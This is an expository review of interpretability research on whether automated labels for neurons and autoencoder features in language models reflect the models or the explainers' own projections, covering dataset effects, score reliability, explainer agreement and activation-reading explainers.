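The best-known example comes from the older language model BERT. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and recorded the 768 numbers that represent each sentence in its final layer. They treated each number as a neuron and looked at the ten sentences that activated it most.

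For neuron 221, the top-activating sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described a past event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who had seen only one of these lists could have confidently written a label that described that list correctly.

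To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any property the sentences shared. Some sets contained the top-activating sentences for a neuron. Others contained those for a random direction, meaning a random mixture of the 768 numbers, or sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which dataset each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Two people judged each set:

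| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.1 |

Neuron 221 was typical. The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. Random directions showed clear patterns as often as neurons did, although there is no reason to expect a random direction to represent a single concept.

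The annotators also seem to have imagined some of the patterns. In 15 of the 29 random sets, at least one of the two annotators reported a pattern, and in 11 of those the other saw nothing. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns both annotators saw to topics common in the datasets, and suspect that some of the others came from an annotator's "(overactive) imagination". One annotator reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another reported 23 in 40 sets. But annotators agreed far more often about top-activating sentences, so imagination probably doesn't explain most of the patterns there.

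### Why the patterns didn't carry over

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace most of the illusion to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each sentence is a point in a space with 768 dimensions, and each neuron is a direction in that space. They call a concept global if moving in some direction from any starting point leads to more and more sentences about it. A dataset-level concept also has such a direction, but only within the region where one dataset's sentences lie. Sentences about a local concept sit close together, but no direction leads to more and more of them.

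To look for global concepts, the researchers sorted each dataset's sentences by a neuron's activation, divided them into fifths and counted how often a given word appeared in each fifth. The counts would rise or fall steadily by chance 1.7 percent of the time, in 2 of the 120 possible orders. They did so for 23 to 30 percent of the neuron-word pairs in any one dataset, but for only 1.9 percent across all four datasets.

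BERT seems to have some global directions. If the four datasets were independent, chance would produce a steady trend in all of them only about one time in 13 million. But fewer than a tenth of the trends in any one dataset also appeared in all the others. The tokens with the most trends across all four datasets were quotation marks and common words such as "can", "is" and "are". Someone reading ten sentences about songs would easily miss such a pattern.

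Local concepts could explain why even random directions give clear patterns. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the ten sentences furthest out in any direction may well come from the same cluster. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances between top-activating sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances had an average overlap of 0.026 for groups of sentences where annotators had found a pattern, and 0.010 for other groups. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but both numbers are small on a scale that goes up to 1, so local clustering may be only part of the explanation.

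The clusters also differ between datasets. A simple classifier could usually tell which dataset a sentence came from, so each dataset occupies its own part of the space and has its own outermost sentences. Some of these are just odd. The most isolated 1 percent of the Quora questions accounted for 48 percent of the top activations in that dataset, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most isolated 10 percent.

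Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, agree that the choice of dataset matters but think there is another cause, which is that the annotators saw only top-activating sentences. As in the earlier example of formal prose, such sentences can't show whether a label also fits many inactive cases. (Scoring labels on top-activating examples alone also fails one of the paper's sanity checks.)

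Neuron 221 may be an example of this. Quora probably has many other questions about songs, and if the neuron was inactive on most of them, the song label was wrong even for Quora. Checking those questions could have revealed such a mistake without a second dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues didn't report such a check, so we can't tell how many labels were accurate for the dataset they were based on. The labels would have to be accurate there if the neurons really did different things in different kinds of text.

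Another response is to use a mixed dataset from the start. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) took their examples from the Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic writing. Every set of top-activating examples came from at least two parts of it. They also chose neurons that help predict one particular word, expecting these neurons to behave more consistently. They thought these choices might avoid the illusion, but warned that it could return if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

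### The same neurons with different photographs

Changing the dataset can change a label even when no language model or person interprets the examples. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a network that recognises 365 types of scene. They labelled its neurons twice with Network Dissection, which matches neurons to outlined objects. One run used ADE20k, a dataset of 19,733 images, and the other used Pascal, which has 10,103.

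In both datasets, 123 neurons had a label that passed the method's threshold, an overlap of 0.04. The main text reports that 60 of them got very different labels from the two datasets, while the appendix, which lists every neuron, gives 69. Here are five of the neurons, with the overlap in brackets:

| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus (0.07) | bus (0.20) |
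| 435 | runway (0.07) | airplane (0.19) |
| 239 | pool table (0.07) | horse (0.17) |
| 257 | tent (0.04) | bus (0.28) |
| 446 | pool table (0.19) | TV (0.09) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues counted the first two pairs as the same or similar. The other three show how large the changes could be.

Network Dissection applies the same rule to every neuron and uses no assumptions about what neurons usually do, so the changes must come from the images and the names attached to them, not from an explainer's projection. About half of the labels changed without any projection, so getting a different label when a feature is relabeled with new data is not enough to show that an explainer is projecting.

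Pascal and ADE20k contain quite different pictures. Dogs appear in 12 percent of Pascal's images but 0.5 percent of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

The changes might also mean that the neurons are polysemantic, with each dataset revealing a different part of what they respond to. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for this and found only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the threshold for both of their labels. But the check could miss some polysemantic neurons, because the overlap score can't exceed the total area of the object divided by the total area where the neuron is active. If ADE20k had hardly any horses, a neuron that responded to every one of them would still score close to zero for "horse".

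Chance may also have contributed, especially to labels such as "tent", which barely passed the threshold. Labelling the neurons again with a second sample of ADE20k would have shown how often labels change when the kind of image stays the same. The experiment rules out projection by an explainer, but without that comparison it can't separate real differences in behaviour from sampling noise.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found a related result with TCAV, a method that looks for the direction in a network that best separates images containing a concept from images that don't. They found directions for 32 concepts in each of two datasets. The directions identified their concepts fairly well, but the two directions for the same concept were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.078 (−0.024 for "rock"). These look much like the dataset-level directions in BERT, though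 a network may also have several directions that identify rocks equally well.

### What a fixed list leaves out

A dataset with outlined objects also determines which labels are possible. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a third method, which explains a network's predictions as weighted combinations of listed concepts. For the scene "hockey arena", the main concepts included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. If a dataset has no outlined ice rinks, the method can only use the listed concepts that best match the network's predictions, even if they have little to do with hockey.

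Network Dissection, too, may label a neuron that responds to something not on its list if a listed object overlaps with the neuron's response by 4 percent. The threshold lets the method leave a neuron unlabelled, but a low threshold allows many loose matches.

Adding more names to the list would help only up to a point, because the images also matter. Ramaswamy and colleagues estimated that limit by keeping the network's visual features and retraining only its last layer to reproduce the original predictions on each probe dataset. The retrained layer matched 75.7 percent of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7 percent with Pascal. It could use every visual feature, including those with no name, so they treat these figures as an upper limit on how well an explanation built from named concepts could do. The match was 89.3 percent for a bird classifier tested on images much like those it was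 trained on.

An explainer that writes free text can use any words, but it still can't learn from examples that aren't in the dataset. Unlike Network Dissection, it can produce a plausible guess in place of the missing examples.

### Relabelling features with new text

For language models, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed one step of the labelling process at a time. They studied autoencoder features from the small model Pythia-160M and the larger Swiss model Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 active features per experiment. Gemini Flash wrote the labels unless stated otherwise:

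- **Corpus:** Gemini wrote a separate label from the top ten passages in each of four collections. These were the Pile, which had also supplied the training text for the autoencoders, C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia, and computer code from GitHub.
- **Draw:** Gemini wrote five labels for each feature, each from ten passages picked at random from the feature's top 100 in the Pile.
- **Explainer:** Gemini and GPT-4o mini each wrote a label from the same ten passages.
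- **Paraphrase:** Gemini reworded each label three times, with instructions to keep exactly the same meaning.

This means that the explainer wrote new labels for every corpus and every draw. Only the paraphrases kept the original label's content.

Gemini also scored all the labels, using simulation, detection, fuzzing and a test called purity. For purity, it rated how clearly each passage expressed the label. The purity score is high if the passages that activate the feature most are the ones that fit the label.

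To measure how well a feature's score held up, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Suppose features differ from each other with a standard deviation of 0.1, while a single feature's score varies from corpus to corpus with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, and most of the variation in scores comes from changing the corpus. If the second standard deviation were only 0.05, the correlation would be 0.8. The researchers call values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or more good. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when scores for the same feature differ more than scores for different features.

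In each cell, the number for Pythia comes first and the number for Apertus second. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between a feature's labels, which another model computed from their text:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity | Similarity of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 | 0.84, 0.82 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 | 0.89, 0.88 |
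| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 | 0.85, 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 | 0.94, 0.95 |

Detection scores reproduced well when the explainer changed but poorly when the passages changed. Simulation and purity scores followed the same general pattern. Fuzzing scores reproduced poorly throughout, even with paraphrases, but their averages were only between 0.51 and 0.57. When nearly every label does little better than guessing, there are few real differences between features to reproduce.

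The study mainly aimed to test whether people can use these scores to compare autoencoder designs. Corpus, draw, explainer and wording together accounted for far more of the variation in scores than the design did. Rankings of individual features were also unreliable. The ten features with the best simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as often as chance would predict. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the scoring with several draws, and offer a checklist of what to report.

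### Why a score can move when the label doesn't

These correlations describe scores, and a score can change even if the label stays the same. Feature 2208 in Pythia got almost the same label on all five draws, about algebraic equations and usually variable assignments, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Because the label barely changed, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the variation in scores to the passages used to test it.

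The average simulation scores also changed from draw to draw, and the five draws ranked in the same order in both models. The mean across all features was 0.52 on the third draw and −0.12 on the fifth in Pythia, and 0.46 and −0.13 in Apertus. If each feature's passages had varied independently, the differences should have mostly cancelled out in an average over so many features. Something that all the features shared probably moved the scores, perhaps the way the researchers selected test passages for each draw. The version of the correlation they used for draws counts such a shared shift as instability in every feature, which helps explain the negative values it gave for simulation and purity.

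The average detection score barely changed between draws, but each test used only about ten active and ten inactive passages. One different answer from the scorer therefore changes a score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation of the scores in that experiment. Low correlations are unsurprising when a single answer matters that much.

Both explainers' labels were tested on the same passages, so the high correlations between explainers may arise partly because some features had easy passages and scored well with both. A correlation of 0.85 means that the two labels for a feature did about equally well on those passages, but they could still attribute different concepts to it.

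### Did the labels themselves change?

Van der Ben and colleagues say that labels stayed similar while scores changed. This is well supported for some features, such as 2208, but less so for labels from different corpora, where the average similarity was 0.84 and 0.82. Similarity at about this level can mean little. The labels for feature 4081 in Apertus had an average similarity of 0.81, yet the researchers see no obvious common concept in them. They were about titles and headings in the Pile, the ends of phrases in C4, passive constructions in Wikipedia and assembly language, a low-level kind of programming code, in the GitHub code.

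On this scale, 0.82 is compatible with almost complete disagreement. The score may be high because all the labels are short descriptions of text. We can't tell from the averages how many features got a new meaning with each corpus.

A feature's simulation scores can stay stable even when its labels change greatly. Feature 63699, also in Apertus, had labels about headings, physical properties, the attribution of statements, and assembly language, but its scores stayed between 0.68 and 0.82. Similar labels can also have unstable scores.

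The paper prints labels from all four corpora for only four features, and for three of them the GitHub label was about assembly language. One of the three is in Pythia, and its labels from the other corpora were about product descriptions and about disclosures or directives. All three features may respond to assembly code, but it seems at least as likely that assembly files are among the unusual texts in the GitHub sample and activate many features, as the Snoop Dogg question did in BERT. If so, these GitHub labels mostly describe the dataset.

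The fourth feature more likely reflects a real difference between domains. Its labels were about bacteria, diseases and infections in three of the corpora and about computer viruses in the GitHub code. All four labels had fairly high simulation scores, from 0.69 to 0.88, and van der Ben and colleagues suggest that the feature responds to a broader idea of viruses or infection. A reader who saw only the GitHub label would understand the feature too narrowly, but the label wouldn't be made up.

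The researchers argue that differences between domains can't explain all the instability, because scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which they describe as general web text. This argument is weaker than it looks because the Pile also contains code, books and academic papers, so the two collections differ in content. The overlap in top features that they quote for this pair, 0.68 times the chance level, is also the same figure they report in their full results for all pairs of corpora in Pythia.

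Small samples could explain much of this. Each corpus had 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens in total, while Paulo and colleagues used 10 million. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active anywhere in the Pile sample, only 143 were active in at least ten passages. For the others, the explainer had fewer than ten examples, which makes coincidences and guesses more likely. The prompt told the explainer to say so if the pattern was unclear, but none of the 31 labels printed in the paper does this, though some of them are cut short.

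Labels from different draws of passages from the same corpus had average similarities of 0.89 and 0.88, compared with 0.84 and 0.82 for labels from different corpora. This suggests that changing the corpus affects labels more than redrawing passages from the same one. It doesn't show whether the extra change comes from the features or from the explainer's guesses about unfamiliar material. Testing each label on the other corpora would help, because a label should still work there if it is right about the feature as a whole, but fail if it describes only its own corpus.

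Only the explainer experiment held the passages fixed. Gemini and GPT-4o mini read the same ten passages for each feature, and their labels had average similarities of 0.85 and 0.84. Gemini's labels for different draws of passages were more similar than that, so changing the explainer altered the labels more than changing the draw did. Some of the difference is probably style, since GPT-4o mini tends to write longer labels. Any difference in content must come from what each explainer took from the passages or added to them.

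## What changes when the explainer changes

When two explainers produce different labels from the same passages, as Gemini and GPT-4o mini did for van der Ben and colleagues, one may be projecting or may only have misread the evidence. And if two explainers have the same expectations, they may produce the same label.

### Three labels for every feature

In DECODE (November 2026), Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as explainers to collect three labels for each of the 16,384 features in their Gemma 2 9B autoencoder.

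These explainers didn't all get the same inputs. Kim and colleagues gave Llama 20 passages per feature, five from each quarter of the feature's range of activation strengths. They took the other two sets of labels from Neuronpedia, which had set up the inputs differently. If Llama's label differs from the other two, the passages may be the reason. But agreement is slightly stronger evidence when the explainers saw different passages, because a coincidence in one batch is less likely to turn up in another.

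To measure agreement, Kim and colleagues compared the phrases in the labels:

1. They split each label into phrases and used another model to group phrases with similar meanings.
2. They gave each explainer a total weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases, so that a long label would not count for more than a short one.
3. They added up the weights in each group and multiplied the sum by a factor for the number of explainers in the group. The factor is 1 for three explainers, ½ for two and 0 for one.
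4. They added the results for all the groups and divided by three.

In symbols,

agreement = ⅓ Σ *W*ₖ (*n*ₖ − 1) / 2

where *W*ₖ is the total weight in group *k* and *n*ₖ is the number of explainers with a phrase in it.

Suppose Llama writes "legal documents" and "formal tone", GPT writes "legal text", and Gemini writes "contracts and rulings" and "formal language". The legal group has a weight of ½ + 1 + ½ = 2 and includes all three explainers, so it contributes 2. The formal group has a weight of 1 and includes two explainers, so it contributes ½. The agreement is 2.5 / 3, or 0.83.

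This calculation does not use the recorded activations. If the feature responded only to the word "hereby", the agreement would still be 0.83. Partly for this reason, Kim and colleagues combined the measure with label scores and human judgement.

The three researchers who sorted these features, mostly by means of a classifier, used five categories:

| Judgement | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 |
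|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Labels miss a surface pattern | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Labels miss the context, such as topic or tone | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Feature is noisy | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The second and third rows are very rough because they are based on two to six hand-sorted features per researcher. The researchers' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65 against the more careful reference set, where a perfect match would score 1, while the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contained many difficult features, so the classifier may do better on features outside it.

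Kim and colleagues attribute noisy features to the autoencoder, because a better explainer could not find a pattern that isn't there. But the explainers labeled these features anyway, so projection may be most common in a category that the paper doesn't attribute to the explainer. It would help to know how often the three explainers agreed about these features, since agreement on a pattern that doesn't exist would suggest a shared tendency to project.

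Labels can also influence the people who check them. One researcher found no concept in the passages for feature 582, then took "careful examination of records" from the explainers' shared phrases. After rereading the passages, the researcher found several mismatches and rejected the labels. Another researcher usually read the shared phrases first. For feature 10361 the phrase was "missing", and this researcher found few matches and rejected the labels. The researcher later noticed that the passages expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". Kim and colleagues attribute three such reversals to the reading order and recommend looking at the passages first. The two researchers who did so made no reversals of this kind.

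### People against language models

In a comparison by Paulo and colleagues using 2024 models, people's labels scored about as well as those from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did somewhat worse, with a median of 0.70 on both fuzzing and detection. However, people labelled only 100 features, and similar medians don't show that the explainers wrote similar labels or did well on the same features.

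A 2026 forum report by Parkhamchuk and Payne seems to contradict this result. Its summary lists 58 percent for human experts, 82 percent for an automated agent, and 84 percent for Delphi. The agent was a language model with tools for writing test sentences and changing a feature's activity. The experts had similar tools on Neuronpedia.

The summary compares different things, however. The experts' 58 percent is their detection score, while the other two figures are averages over three tests. These are the full results for the 27 features that all three methods labelled:

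| Source of the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts still came last on the embedding test, but they were close behind. This test turns the label and the passages into vectors and checks whether the label is more similar to the active passages than to the inactive ones. The experts were far behind in detection and fuzzing, where, unlike in the embedding test, a language model has to work out what the label implies. The embedding test may be too lenient to separate good labels from mediocre ones, but the pattern suggests that the scorer had trouble applying the experts' labels.

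For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5 percent on detection. The experts wrote that the feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and to "to" in "to date", and their label scored 59 percent. Given Delphi's score, "so far" must have appeared in nearly all the active test passages and almost none of the inactive ones. The experts' label also covers "so far", and its two extra phrases are unlikely to have appeared in many inactive passages, so a scorer that applied it correctly should have done nearly as well.

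The experts labeled another feature as grammatical words in nonstandard uses. This label scored 30.5 percent on detection and 26.5 percent on fuzzing, far worse than guessing. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that it held up in manual tests, so the scorer may have applied it almost backwards.

The experts wrote their labels to cover edge cases and effects on the model's output, which may explain why they did worse than the people in the study by Paulo and colleagues. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the automated labels and did the scoring, so any of its wording habits could have helped those labels. As Parkhamchuk and Payne improved the agent's instructions, it began to write labels more like Delphi's, because such labels scored higher. Across the 27 features, the two methods' scores correlated at 0.81. Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as a sign that the labels had become similar in style, though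 the scores would also correlate if some features were simply easier to label.

The people's lower scores therefore don't show that they projected more than the models did. Testing that would require comparing the labels with what the features do, and even then 27 features would be a small sample.

### How much agreement is worth

Graphologists' judgments match each other much more closely than they match the facts, and explainers' labels could do the same. The more often explainers would agree on a label even if it were wrong, the less their agreement supports it.

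Suppose each feature responds either to a topic or to a spelling rule, and an explainer writes topic labels for 90 percent of topic features and 80 percent of spelling features. A topic label then multiplies the odds that a feature responds to a topic by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If three such explainers make their mistakes independently and all give a feature a topic label, together they multiply the odds by 1.125³, or about 1.4. If each wrote topic labels for only 10 percent of spelling features, the same agreement would multiply the odds by 9³, or 729.

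These numbers are invented, and real explainers are unlikely to make independent mistakes, so a third explainer may add almost nothing to the second, even if it comes from a different company. The test with made-up spelling features, suggested earlier, would measure how often explainers make this mistake.

### Explainers that read activations

The explainers described so far all read passages, but some newer ones receive the subject model's activations instead. Researchers can write a prompt that asks the explainer to describe a placeholder, then replace the placeholder's vector with an activation from the subject model, so that the explainer describes the activation. The description usually covers everything the subject model represents at some point in a text, although the same method can label a single feature.

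This avoids the problem of choosing passages, but the explainer still has its own knowledge and expectations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the knowledge in the descriptions comes from the subject model or the explainer. Their study, which first appeared in September 2025, tests two methods. Patchscopes inserts the activation from one token and needs no training if the explainer is a copy of the subject model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts activations from a whole passage and trains the explainer to answer questions about them.

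Earlier researchers had tested these methods with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. Li and colleagues added a baseline that received the original text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B as both subject and explainer, the baseline averaged 64 percent accuracy. LIT also scored 64 percent, and Patchscopes scored 38 percent.

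LIT must have used the activations to identify the country or athlete in the question, since it never saw the text. But it may have extracted nothing else from them. Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then had Llama answer from the reconstruction. Llama again got about 64 percent right. An explainer could therefore recover the words "United States" from the activations and supply "dollar" from its own memory. The answer would be correct even if the subject model had never learned the country's currency.

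### Giving the two models different knowledge

To separate the two sources, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They trained the subject model on biographies of these people and interviews with them, but did not show these texts to the explainer.

In the first version, the details fitted the stereotypes of each name, and LIT gave the right country for 72 percent of the people. In a second version, Li and colleagues shuffled the details among the people, and LIT's score for countries fell to 3 percent. The explainers' answers matched the original, stereotyped details better than the shuffled ones the subject model had learned. In a third version, the names and details were all made up, and both methods scored zero on all six questions.

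The shuffled version appears to show projection, but the explainer could instead have read the stereotypes in the subject model's activations. The subject model had started as an ordinary Llama model, so it probably knew the stereotypes too. Its activations for an Italian-sounding name may still have contained "Italy" after it learned that this person came from somewhere else.

Reversing the roles avoids this problem. Li and colleagues taught made-up facts to the explainer and used a subject model that had never seen them. Here are the scores averaged over the six questions:

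| Who had learned the made-up facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model only | 0% | 0% |
| Both models | 35% | 24% |
| Explainer only | 37% | 27% |

The explainers performed as well when the subject model lacked the facts as when it had them. An explainer that reported only what was in the activations would have failed in the last row.

The percentages exaggerate how much the explainers remembered about each person. In the last two rows, each question had at most ten possible answers, so guesses from the list would often have been right. Patchscopes also had many attempts per question and needed only one to be correct. The first row used a version with more possible answers, which made lucky guesses rarer. But even a lucky guess in the last row contained a made-up name that only the explainer had learned, so its content can't have come from the subject model.

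Li and colleagues used models with about eight billion parameters and asked direct questions, which may encourage guessing. Explainers that describe an activation without being asked a question have fewer cues to base an answer on.

### False details and true themes

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published an explainer of this kind in May 2026. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe, it consists of two models that both start as copies of the subject model. The first turns an activation *h* into a few paragraphs of text. The second receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation, giving *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* close to *h*:

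share explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average would give 0, and a perfect reconstruction would give 1. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Training does not involve checking whether the explainer's text is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this separately by having Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the explainer's claims about the passage the subject model had been reading, which are easy to check because the passage is known. The explainer made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly level throughout training.

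Most of the false claims were still related to the passage. For a passage about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, the explainer generated a false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the Korean title of the dynasty's annals. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. Claims that the explainer repeated at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

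An explainer that can detect the theme but not the details might well produce this pattern by filling in plausible details from its training. Such projection would be particularly misleading because a reader who knew the theme would find the details convincing.

But a claim can be false about the passage and still reflect something in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, the explainer described "rabbit" as the final token. The word had not appeared yet, but Claude normally ended the next line with it. The researchers then replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words such as "carrots", and used the second model to turn the edit into a change in Claude's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time. The explainer had apparently described a word that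 Claude was preparing to use as one that Claude had already read.

The same could be true of the Korean title, since a passage about the dynasty's records might make a model likely to mention its annals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from the descriptions to see which ones helped rebuild the activation. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones. This doesn't settle the question, because the second model can get the theme of Korean history even from an invented title. The results were also too noisy to judge individual claims.

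### What the first summaries left behind

The style of the descriptions is easier to trace. The first model produced nonsense without preparation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by training it on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. Opus saw passages but no activations. The researchers prompted it to say what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each passage, and they admit that this "leads the witness".

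The summaries had short paragraphs with bold headings, and the explainers kept this style through all the later training. They would use it whatever the activation contained, so it counts as projection by the rough test. That matters little if only the layout is affected. But the prompt also told Opus to finish by describing the very end of the passage, and the description of the couplet finishes with a paragraph about its "final token". So the explainer may have learned from the summaries which aspects of an activation to mention, as well as how to lay them out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the summaries inevitably introduced unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

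Starting from a copy of the subject model also makes it harder to tell where the information in a description came from. In one test, the subject was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed biases in reward models (models that score answers during training). An explainer made from this version sometimes named the Oxford study, even though the data later used to train it as an explainer did not mention the study. The name could have come from the subject's activations or from what the explainer had itself learned from the same documents.

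An auditor who wants to know whether the model ever learned about the study may not need to know whether an explanation comes from the explainer's memory or the model's, because both come from the same training. The difference matters if the auditor wants to know whether the model was using that knowledge when it wrote a particular answer. Explainers for a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never mentioned reward models. This suggests that the activations played some part, since the explainer's memory alone should have worked equally well at both layers. An explainer made from a version of Haiku that had never read the documents would give a clearer answer.

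### Models that explain themselves

Copies have an advantage too. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that models learn to explain their own features better than unrelated models do, even stronger ones. The study first appeared in November 2025. The researchers inserted the directions of autoencoder features from Llama 3.1 8B into several explainers and trained them to produce the features' Neuronpedia labels. They then tested the explainers on new features and on whole activations:

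| Explainer | Similarity to the subject's activations | Match with Neuronpedia label | Simulation, features | Simulation, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject) | identical | 76 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 77 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85% | 77 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21% | 74 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 70 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

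A language model rates the match out of 100. The explainers' scores are fairly close on features, and Llama 3.1 70B scores the same as the subject model on simulation. Their scores differ much more on whole activations, which none of the explainers had trained on.

Li, Guo and colleagues describe the advantage as privileged access to a model's own workings, but an explainer doesn't have to be the same model as its subject. Llama 3 8B did just as well as the subject model. When the subject was Gemma 2 9B, its instruction-tuned version scored 57 on the match with existing labels, while Gemma itself scored 43 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 34. An explainer seems to need activations similar to the subject's, so that it can read the subject's vectors much as it reads its own.

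Two further results suggest that an unrelated model spends much of its training learning how to read the vectors. When the researchers did not first train a conversion between Llama 3.1 70B's activations and the subject model's, Llama 3.1 70B's match fell from 74 to 64 and its score on whole activations fell from 0.34 to 0.13. And with only 0.8 percent of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71 percent of its final match, while Qwen reached 35 percent of its own.

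Familiarity therefore helps an explainer read what is in an activation, but it also makes the explainer's own additions harder to detect, because a closely related model has learned most of the same things as the subject model. But shared knowledge can't explain all of the advantage. The explainer had to describe thousands of different features, and one that ignored the vectors could not have matched the labels to the features.

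The existing labels limit what we can learn about projection from this experiment, since the explainers learned from them. Of 100 of the worst-rated answers, Li, Guo and colleagues blamed the Neuronpedia label for about 43 percent and the new explainer for about 27 percent. For example, one feature was active on phrases like "rather than". Its Neuronpedia label was about computing terms, but the new explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

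An explainer trained on thousands of labels can learn to avoid mistakes like this, because they vary from label to label and tend to average out. It would still learn a mistake that skews most labels in the same direction. For example, if the original explainer regularly described spelling rules as topics, the new one would learn to do the same, and it would match the existing labels more closely as a result.

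### Projection or only disagreement

The best evidence of projection is the experiment in which only the explainer knew the made-up facts, because the subject model could not have supplied them. The bold headings are also projected, but they affect a description's form more than its claims. Some of the invented details in Anthropic's descriptions are probably projected too, though the "rabbit" example shows that checking details against the passage isn't enough to identify which ones.

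When passage-reading explainers label the same feature differently, the cause could be projection or a misreading. In DECODE, the explainers also had different inputs, which could account for the difference. Comparisons between people and models establish even less, because they compare scores, which depend partly on how the scorer interprets each label. The advantage of self-explanation shows that some explainers read activations better than others, but not how much explainers add of their own.

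The clearest result comes from explainers that read activations and answer questions. Most published labels come from explainers that read passages, and these may project familiar concepts onto features to a different extent. An explainer given forty passages about a feature may rely much less on its own knowledge than one given a single vector, or it may have more familiar topics to choose from.

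## Whether tests of a label catch a projected concept

A projected label need not mislead anyone if a test exposes it. How much a test can expose depends on which texts it uses and how it turns the scorer's predictions into a score.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Most scores draw on two quantities. Recall is the share of the inputs activating a feature that fit its label. Precision is the share of the inputs fitting the label that activate the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with six pictures showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so the correct label is "pet". The last column gives the overlap score that Network Dissection uses, here counted in whole pictures:

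| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
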